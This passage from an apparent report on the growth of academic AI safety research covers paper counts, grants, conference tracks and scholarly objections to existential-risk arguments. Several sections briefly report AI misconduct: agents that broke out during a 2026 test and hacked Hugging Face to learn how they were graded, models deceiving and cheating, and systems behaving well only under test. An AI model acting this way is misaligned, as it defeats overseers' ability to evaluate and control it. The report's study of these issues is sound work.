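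Only 25 of the 89 respondents were students, faculty or staff at a university, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. With so few people, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the increase may have come from social pressure, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether the increase lasted. Field's randomised reading experiment had found no clear effect.

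Before Soares's talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) had found about 40% agreement with the same sentence among students two years earlier. The two groups differ in age and background, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the gap shows that the views of people who attend a talk on AI risk are a misleading guide to opinion across a university.

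Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much a programme changes people and how much it attracts people who were already changing. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 review, found that none of 17 programmes had published results for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Programmes that tried to estimate what participants would have done otherwise did so by asking the participants.

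Some programmes could measure their effects better with little extra effort. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's technical course had 150 applicants and accepted about 58, and the organisers acknowledge that their selection is unreliable. They could have drawn lots among the borderline applicants and surveyed everyone in the draw a year later. Comparing those admitted with those turned away would show how the course affects people who want to take it, though not how it would affect a professor who had never thought of applying.

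## Papers, conferences, grants and academic posts

Academics give up months of other work to write a paper, so publications are a more demanding test of whether they have changed than survey answers. Publications changed later than survey answers did, but then changed quickly.

### From nine papers to 999

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, separating work on the safety of advanced models from related topics such as fairness, hallucinations and general reliability.

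| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority, but only about 1% of the papers accepted that year were on the subject. The share of papers on safety more than quadrupled over the next two years.

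The share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the real increase was about twelvefold. The rise of eight percentage points is less sensitive to such errors.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same pattern at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, where safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts include the same three large conferences, relied on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sorted papers into nearly the same subfields. Silva did repeat the first screening on a sample with another developer's model, and the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics.

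### How a topic can triple and stand still

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Because AI research as a whole has grown so much, almost any topic in the field can show a large increase in papers.

The ten conferences in Silva's study accepted 6,946 papers with usable abstracts in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. A topic that made up 2% of them in both years would have grown from 139 papers to 403 without attracting a larger share of the field's attention. Something similar happened to safety on a small scale between 2020 and 2021, when the number of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 26 to 31 but their share fell from 0.71% to 0.66%.

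Silva's 38-fold increase in safety papers is the product of 2.9-fold growth in the conferences and 13-fold growth in safety's share of their papers. Only the growth in share is evidence that researchers' priorities changed.

### A broader definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, counts English-language articles from the whole research literature instead of a few conferences. It defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The examples in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* include alignment, but also explainability, bias and robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs). The definition leaves out most work on privacy and usually leaves out research agendas, so it would probably exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that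 did most to bring the subject into machine learning.

ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and wrote rules for guessing whether others were about safety. They used the rules to roughly label a larger set, then trained a classifier on that set to sort the rest. Some rules used keywords, and at least one used the year of publication. If a rule treated older articles as less likely to be about safety, the count would exaggerate growth, though ETO gives no reason to think this effect was large.

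ETO has released three editions. The first two rows below come from its *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The totals in the last row are estimates calculated from the national figures on ETO's *AI safety* page and the matching page for all AI research.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research | With American authors |
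|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | – | About 3% | 21% |

The editions are not comparable, so the changes down the columns don't show that safety's share has started to rise or that American researchers have lost interest. The 2018–2023 edition has about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), while the next edition has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. It probably fell because ETO had revised its data on where authors work, as it explained in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

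Growth within one edition is safer to use. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled. Safety's share, which was 2% for the whole period, could therefore have doubled at most. In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and all AI articles by 35%, so safety's share rose by about a quarter. Over the same five years, safety's share at the three machine-learning conferences rose more than twelvefold.

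Both results can be right. Robustness, explainability and bias were already established topics in 2019, and they dominate ETO's broad count, while work on the safety of highly capable models started from almost nothing. ETO also includes thousands of journals and conferences where people apply AI to medicine or engineering and have little reason to study alignment. So the change is large among researchers who develop machine-learning methods but small across everyone who publishes on AI.

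### Who writes the papers, and about what

In ETO's latest data, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities or academic institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua in Beijing with 588. Companies and universities study different things. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), most corporate papers on governing AI look at how a model performs apart from how it is used, and only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias in language models.

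The best evidence that safety research has spread beyond people recruited by field-building is the growth in papers with no tie to the community that already worried about AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked each safety paper for a tie to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Four of the nine papers from 2019 had none, compared with 804 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, which hardly affects the result. However, many of the new authors may be PhD students who started after 2022 rather than established researchers who switched to safety.

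Few of the papers are directly about catastrophe. Of Silva's safety papers, 72% are about interpretability, alignment training (adjusting a model to behave as people want) or red-teaming (provoking a model into bad behaviour to find its faults). Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways of controlling a system that may act against its users. The same four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3%, in the other count, which includes 2026.

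These percentages understate interest in catastrophic risk. An author may study interpretability because they fear a future system will hide its goals, and much work on catastrophic risk appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts rather than main conference proceedings. But 37% of Silva's safety papers had abstracts that mentioned no harm. Alignment training also makes chatbots more useful, so a company or a professor can have good reasons to work on it without worrying about losing control of AI.

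In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers at Silva's ten conferences for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. In surveys, however, AI researchers have consistently ranked misinformation and bias as greater concerns than loss of control. Their publications and their main worries are evidently poor guides to each other.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshops

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They turned the worry about wrong objectives into five research problems, illustrated with a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects), or switch off its camera so it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to learn which objects people want to keep without asking about each one (scalable oversight). While trying new ways to mop,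 it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

A PhD student could run experiments on each of these problems with the systems of 2016. The paper acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking such extreme scenarios. Someone who thought Bostrom's book was nonsense could still work on these problems.

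Two days after the paper appeared, its co-author Jacob Steinhardt helped to hold a workshop at ICML. Steinhardt (2016), in *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, had invited papers on whether a system that performed well in the past would continue to do so, giving self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. A second workshop with the same name followed at NIPS that December, co-sponsored by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The official description, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, presents this second workshop as a contribution to reliability engineering, while CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes it as a workshop with 29 papers "in AI safety" that helps to embed safety in the wider field.

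Both descriptions were accurate. An attendee wrote for the Future of Life Institute that the workshop also covered long-term problems, while two other events at the conference covered only near-term ones. But a researcher who submitted a paper on unusual inputs may not have known that one of the sponsors would count it as progress against existential risk.

These workshops stayed small. ICLR had some 2,600 participants in 2019, and about 100 people came to one of the workshops there, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019).

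The organisers of a 2022 workshop at NeurIPS were somewhat less cautious. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* describes it as, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained well how their work related to existential risk. The description on the conference's own site, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, uses the milder phrase "long-term and long-tail safety risks".

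### AAAI's track and the other conferences' lists

Workshops are side events, and their papers usually count for less in a job application than papers in the main proceedings. AAAI went further and gave the subject a separate track at its annual conference.

The track started in 2023 as "Safe and Robust AI". AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* asked for work on measuring uncertainty, detecting anomalies and verifying software. The programme in AAAI's *Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* (2024) included a paper on recognising malicious web addresses. ETO would probably not have counted that paper, because its definition excludes using AI to address problems that exist independently of AI.

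In 2025 the track became "AI Alignment". AAAI (2025) published its papers in a volume of 586 pages, which is about 65 papers if each filled nine pages. AAAI (2025) also listed superintelligence among the topics in the call for its January 2026 conference. An AAAI panel had doubted in 2009 that there would be an intelligence explosion, but for the February 2027 conference AAAI (2026) replaced the superintelligence heading with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research" and asked how people could tell that their oversight of such systems was failing.

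According to both calls, the track is meant to put alignment "on the same level" as capabilities research. The main track remains far larger, with nearly 29,000 submissions for the 2026 AAAI conference.

The other large conferences have been less consistent. In its 2026 list of topics, ICML put safety under "trustworthy machine learning", together with fairness, privacy and robustness. ICLR put it under "societal considerations". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has no heading for safety; the closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". NeurIPS still accepts many safety papers, so the missing heading is not a sign that the organisers reject the subject. The number of workshops has also grown. ICML (2026) announced several, including workshops on technical AI governance and on the safety and security of AI agents.

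### Grants, centres and posts

The first large grants came from donors who were worried about advanced AI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, for 37 projects, most of them at universities. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. The Future of Life Institute later began to fund PhD students through a fellowship in "AI existential safety".

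Governments and companies followed with their own grants after 2022. The US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Public money matters for academic standing because a grant from a national science agency helps a professor's case for promotion in a way that a wealthy donor's gift may not.

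The donors did not directly fund most of the papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, about 5% of those that could be read in full. The next most often acknowledged philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in eight. These counts understate the donors' influence, since a grant can pay for a centre or a student whose later papers never mention it. They also don't show whether the money changed anyone's views.

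In 2022, Hobbhahn's listeners feared that safety research would harm their chances of an academic job, but it didn't always do so. Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were PhD students when they helped run the 2016 NIPS workshop. Steinhardt is now a professor at Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell is at MIT and has co-chaired AAAI's alignment track for its 2026 and 2027 conferences. These two careers don't show what usually happened, because students who chose the subject and failed to find a post are much harder to trace.

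### New work or a new label

Researchers can also be counted in these statistics without changing what they work on. Someone who already proves that robot controllers are stable could apply to a programme on safe learning systems with the same project and a new introduction. The $50,000 in prizes at NeurIPS in 2022 rewarded authors for connecting their work to existential risk, which some could do by adding a few paragraphs to a finished paper. The organisers required them to engage with existing arguments, but the research could stay the same.

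Conference categories make relabelling easy. In a list of accepted ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, the safety area includes a paper on detecting AI-generated images. Anna Weber, the invented computer-vision professor, could have written it without thinking about alignment. The same list puts a paper on aligning language models with conflicting human preferences under large language models, although its authors tagged it "AI Safety". Anyone who counted safety papers by conference area would include the image-detection paper and miss the alignment one.

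AAAI's alignment track partly guards against relabelling by having reviewers judge whether a paper engages with earlier work on alignment. Silva screened papers twice. The first screening kept 3,172 possible safety papers, deliberately including doubtful ones, and the second removed the 990 in which safety was only a side note. Silva also found that the remaining papers became more committed to safety as their number grew, whereas superficial relabelling would have made them less committed. But Silva's models processed only titles and abstracts, so they could still count a project as safety research if it was relabelled thoroughly enough to put safety at the centre of its abstract.

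Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway, but relabelling would have to be implausibly common to explain all of it. If half of the 999 safety papers from 2026 were relabelled work, the other half would still be 4.2% of accepted papers, about twelve times the share in 2019. About 96% of the 999 would have to be relabelled work to bring the share back down to 0.3%.

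## Objections in academic writing, and how they have changed

A count of safety papers leaves out academics who think the field is working on an imaginary problem. Some of them have explained why, mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly papers that made a systematic case against existential risk. They restated three popular objections as formal arguments and replied to each. Most of the team are philosophers, but their assessment was not neutral, because Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

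Nobody has counted how often academics raised each objection from year to year, so the evidence for a shift consists of prominent examples. The old objections never disappeared completely.

### An opponent's list

Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected about 35 objections and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Objections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Advanced AI is too far off |
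| Technical | 13 | People can always turn it off |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do useful safety work today |
| Ethics | 4 | The smarter beings should win |
| Bias | 6 | Most AI researchers are not worried |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent the problems |

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the sceptics are wrong and wants to reduce scepticism. He likens the more extreme sceptics to people who deny climate change. That comparison requires a scientific consensus, and the consensus he cites is largely within the AI safety community, which many people joined because they were already worried. He also discounts most AI researchers as the "wrong experts" because they don't specialise in safety, which again favours people who were likely to be worried already.

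He is right that researchers whose careers depend on AI have a motive to play down its dangers, but he doesn't discuss the opposite motive of people whose grants depend on AI being dangerous. He also lists the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried under "biased objections", though surveys can test it.

He considers it undeniable that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. This argument concerns misuse, and many academics who reject the alignment problem already accept it.

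His list is still a useful record of what sceptics were saying by 2021. It includes the view that present-day concerns matter more, but has no heading for the charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests, which was one of the best-known objections by 2023.

### Too far off to matter

Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars rests on the premises that advanced AI is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on its dangers until people know roughly what it will look like.

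Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than advanced AI. If the technology is 50 years away and the methods need 60, researchers who start today will finish ten years too late. He adds that the technology might arrive early. Ng could answer that 60 years of work on machines nobody can describe would be mostly guesswork, so the reply does not refute his second premise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did more to weaken that premise, because it proposed experiments researchers could run on the systems of 2016.

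The first premise was a forecast about capability, and it is now out of date. Hinton and Bengio gave it up in 2023. Superintelligence could still be a long way off, but researchers no longer have to imagine the systems they worry about. Yampolskiy's list includes the technical objections that AI can't come up with new plans and that it can't hurt anyone because it has no body. These are just as outdated. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

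### Engineers will take care of it

An academic can accept that advanced AI is close and still expect ordinary engineering to keep it safe. LeCun took this position against Russell in 2019, and some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 held it too.

Swoboda and colleagues call a broader version the "checkpoints" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of resources, automate the economy and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in 2019 when he said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy.

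In their reply, Swoboda and colleagues separate checkpoints before the machine exists from those after. They doubt the later ones would work, because a system that plans and persuades better than people could earn money on financial markets or talk someone into helping it. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, as do the people who are most worried about advanced AI. Pinker's advice is close to what Hinton, Bengio and Russell asked for in October 2025, when they signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The three disagree with Pinker about whether companies will hold back without being forced to, and progress in AI capability can't settle that question.

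A related argument holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so society should work on those failings rather than on science-fiction scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues think this argument faces a dilemma. If it refers to particular failings, there are counterexamples, such as researchers who each act sensibly but whose results are dangerous in combination. If every harmful decision counts as a failing, the argument is true of all technology and offers no practical guidance. Identifying the most important failings may also require studying the catastrophic scenarios that its proponents want to ignore.

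### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, wrote the most developed version of the engineering objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but gradually and under human control.

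Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their reasoning in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a new capability affects society only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve than about how people use them.

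Their argument about safety is largely separate. They argue that a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

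Testing AI systems addresses the old worry that they would follow instructions too literally, like a genie granting a wish, but a system that knew it was being tested could behave well until the test ended. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and protect power grids and computer networks against any attacker, human or not. In their guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

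They also insist that their view doesn't require AI progress to stall. They say that readers who found it more convincing after the disappointing release of GPT-5 had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make it less convincing either. This makes the view harder for events to undermine, but also harder to test. They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

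The best-known reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

The last of these depends on an unusual definition of "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might actually be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. The example supports their opponents at least as well, because the 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid before those measurements.

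### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that its effects on jobs would be slow but rejected the relaxed view of its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that these were separate arguments. They agreed that criminals can use a new capability without waiting for offices to reorganise. They argued that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability, and they wanted governments to strengthen defences in places like hospitals and power grids rather than restrict what companies can release.

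The Hugging Face break-in was harder to reconcile with the essay, because it happened during an evaluation and the essay had placed most of the danger in deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They wrote that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that OpenAI had not used them adequately.

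That last point weakens the engineering objection in general. LeCun assumed that only extraordinarily foolish designers would leave out safeguards. In this case the safeguards existed, but a leading company neglected them, a management failure that he and Pinker had treated as unlikely.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their central claims have held up. The AI agents misbehaved while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, so society got an early warning. This is reasonable evidence that problems appear gradually. But investigators can only study the incidents they discover, so the clumsiness of the agents that people caught is weak evidence about any that escaped notice.

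The two have also changed their tone on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help. In 2025 they said it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology, and thought the field was nowhere close to it. In a July 2026 talk at ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He wrote in an online note that fully closed-loop self-improvement is where human control could break down, and that it would make a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses. He still doubts that automating individual research tasks will get companies there, since people would have to handle everything too vague to specify as a task.

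Critics of the AI industry object to the word "normal" for their own reasons. A law review essay on the site Jotwell praises "normal technology" as a slogan but points out that the argument doesn't cover laws against present harms such as deepfakes. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) urged a university audience that November to reject the label.

### Long arguments and little data

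Some academics object more to the reasoning than to the conclusion. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who complained that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of "if-then contingencies" and fails if any one of them does. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has about a 33% chance of being true, or about 3% if each step has a 50% chance.

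Shermer's point is a good reason not to be certain of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, since 3% is not far below the 5% that AI researchers typically give, and the calculation covers only one route to disaster. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 academic reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, is named after this principle.

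Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) assessed the quality of scholarly arguments about AI and existential risk. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, found 188 publications, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. They report bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and few papers that consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and one assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

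Those papers deserve the criticism, but Omohundro's chess robot example doesn't require the robot to be conscious or to fear death. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that by choosing peer-reviewed articles, they left out most of the books, reports and blog posts in which proponents made their case. Their review therefore shows that the journal literature was weak, but leaves open whether the strongest version of the argument fails.

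They consider these futures impossible to prove or disprove, so they judge them only by plausibility. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the word "speculative", but for risks that research might confirm or rule out. That usage leaves a sceptic more room to change their mind. By early 2026, Bengio had begun to cite observed deception and cheating by AI systems. Such observations weaken the objection that there is no data, though they can't show that small failures will grow into a catastrophe.

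Researchers who study these risks now make similar criticisms. In July 2026, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, a team that includes members of Oxford and Cambridge research centres on AI governance and existential risk, wrote that the idea of losing control of AI "seems to rest on surprisingly weak foundations". They found that even writers who discuss the idea at length don't first establish what control is and what exactly people would lose. They set out to provide those definitions, which more capable AI can't supply.

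### The charge of distraction

The most widely supported objection outside AI safety is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is doing now. Many researchers in AI ethics, the study of problems such as biased software and surveillance, hold this view. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

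The objection that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is older than the extinction statement. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to concerns that Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised in *Nature* in 2016. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, one humanities scholar said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies". The objection became much more prominent in 2023, when company heads signed the extinction statement and *Nature* published its editorial.

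In the fuller version of the objection, AI companies benefit from warnings that AI might end the world, because the warnings make their product sound powerful and so attract investment. On this view, the warnings also let executives present themselves as responsible, dominate the policy debate and steer it towards rules for machines that don't exist yet. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, by Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis, adds that a speculative financial bubble has inflated the existential-risk thesis and that huge spending on hardware hides disappointing revenues.

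El Louadi's point about the bubble could become outdated, because it depends partly on how useful AI turns out to be. But progress in AI gives these critics no reason to drop the rest of the charge, since more powerful AI would give companies more influence and could do more harm in courts, workplaces and elections.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that the chain of causes is mostly unproven. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, so a company that exaggerated them would be taking a strange risk with regulators. An executive's motives also do not affect whether a warning is true. Hinton resigned from Google before he spoke out.

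Both sides cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models. Bareis and colleagues treat the bill as a sign that extinction fears were steering policy, and note that CAIS helped to draft it. Swoboda and colleagues emphasise that the governor vetoed it in 2024 while signing several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. The bill did take up legislators' time, but California still enacted laws on present harms in that session.

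Scholars writing from the perspective of poorer countries are dissatisfied with both camps. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article from 2024, questions why wealthy countries should decide which risk is most important, and quotes a description of them as "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms does not capture what AI could do in the global South. Misinformation campaigns were already disrupting Kenya before large language models existed.

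### Experiments on distraction

Part of the charge can be tested. If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, those who have just read such warnings should worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

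They assigned one group to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

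The warnings had some effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
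| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance.

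Only one of the seven effects suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect did not recur in the third experiment, where the figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any true fall was probably under a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is not very plausible.

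The participants were members of the public who answered straight after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage would do, or how editors, funders and ministers divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether institutions shift their money, expertise and regulatory attention, which was the main worry of critics such as Gebru.

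*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a later test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, is consistent with the experiments. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The study did not measure whether one message reduced concern about another topic, but existential risk is unlikely to distract many people from other topics if it moves them least.

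Silva found that safety papers overtook ethics papers at ten conferences in 2025. This doesn't show that safety research distracted academics from ethics, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the growth in safety research. It would be distraction if authors or reviewers had dropped ethics to make room for safety.

### Whether the two camps can share an agenda

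Some scholars see no need to choose between addressing the harms of existing AI, such as misinformation, and reducing existential risk, because those harms can contribute to it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover.

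Narayanan and Kapoor share the interest in gradual harm but doubt that it would be existential. They think that requiring companies to be more open about their models helps against almost any danger, but that some other policies can't serve both camps. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the power that AI ethics researchers want to break up. Releasing models freely would spread that power but make a dangerous system harder to contain.

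## Differences by career stage, discipline and country

Hobbhahn thought professors were harder to persuade than students, and Krueger kept meeting students whose professors called alignment a waste of time. If they are right, surveys of AI researchers may make the field look more open to arguments about AI risk than it is, because respondents tend to be junior.

### Students and professors

In Hobbhahn's conversations, bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research and some knew too little machine learning to discuss the details. PhD students could follow most of the technical arguments and usually wanted to hear more. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, but their reactions varied a lot, and some professors were intrigued. Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors and told readers not to treat his impression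 as strong evidence.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers a better test. Grace and colleagues report how many respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, using three measures of seniority:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
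| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Time in the field made slightly more difference. The median respondent had five years' experience, so if the 54.4% row covers about half the sample, the share among newcomers was about 61%.

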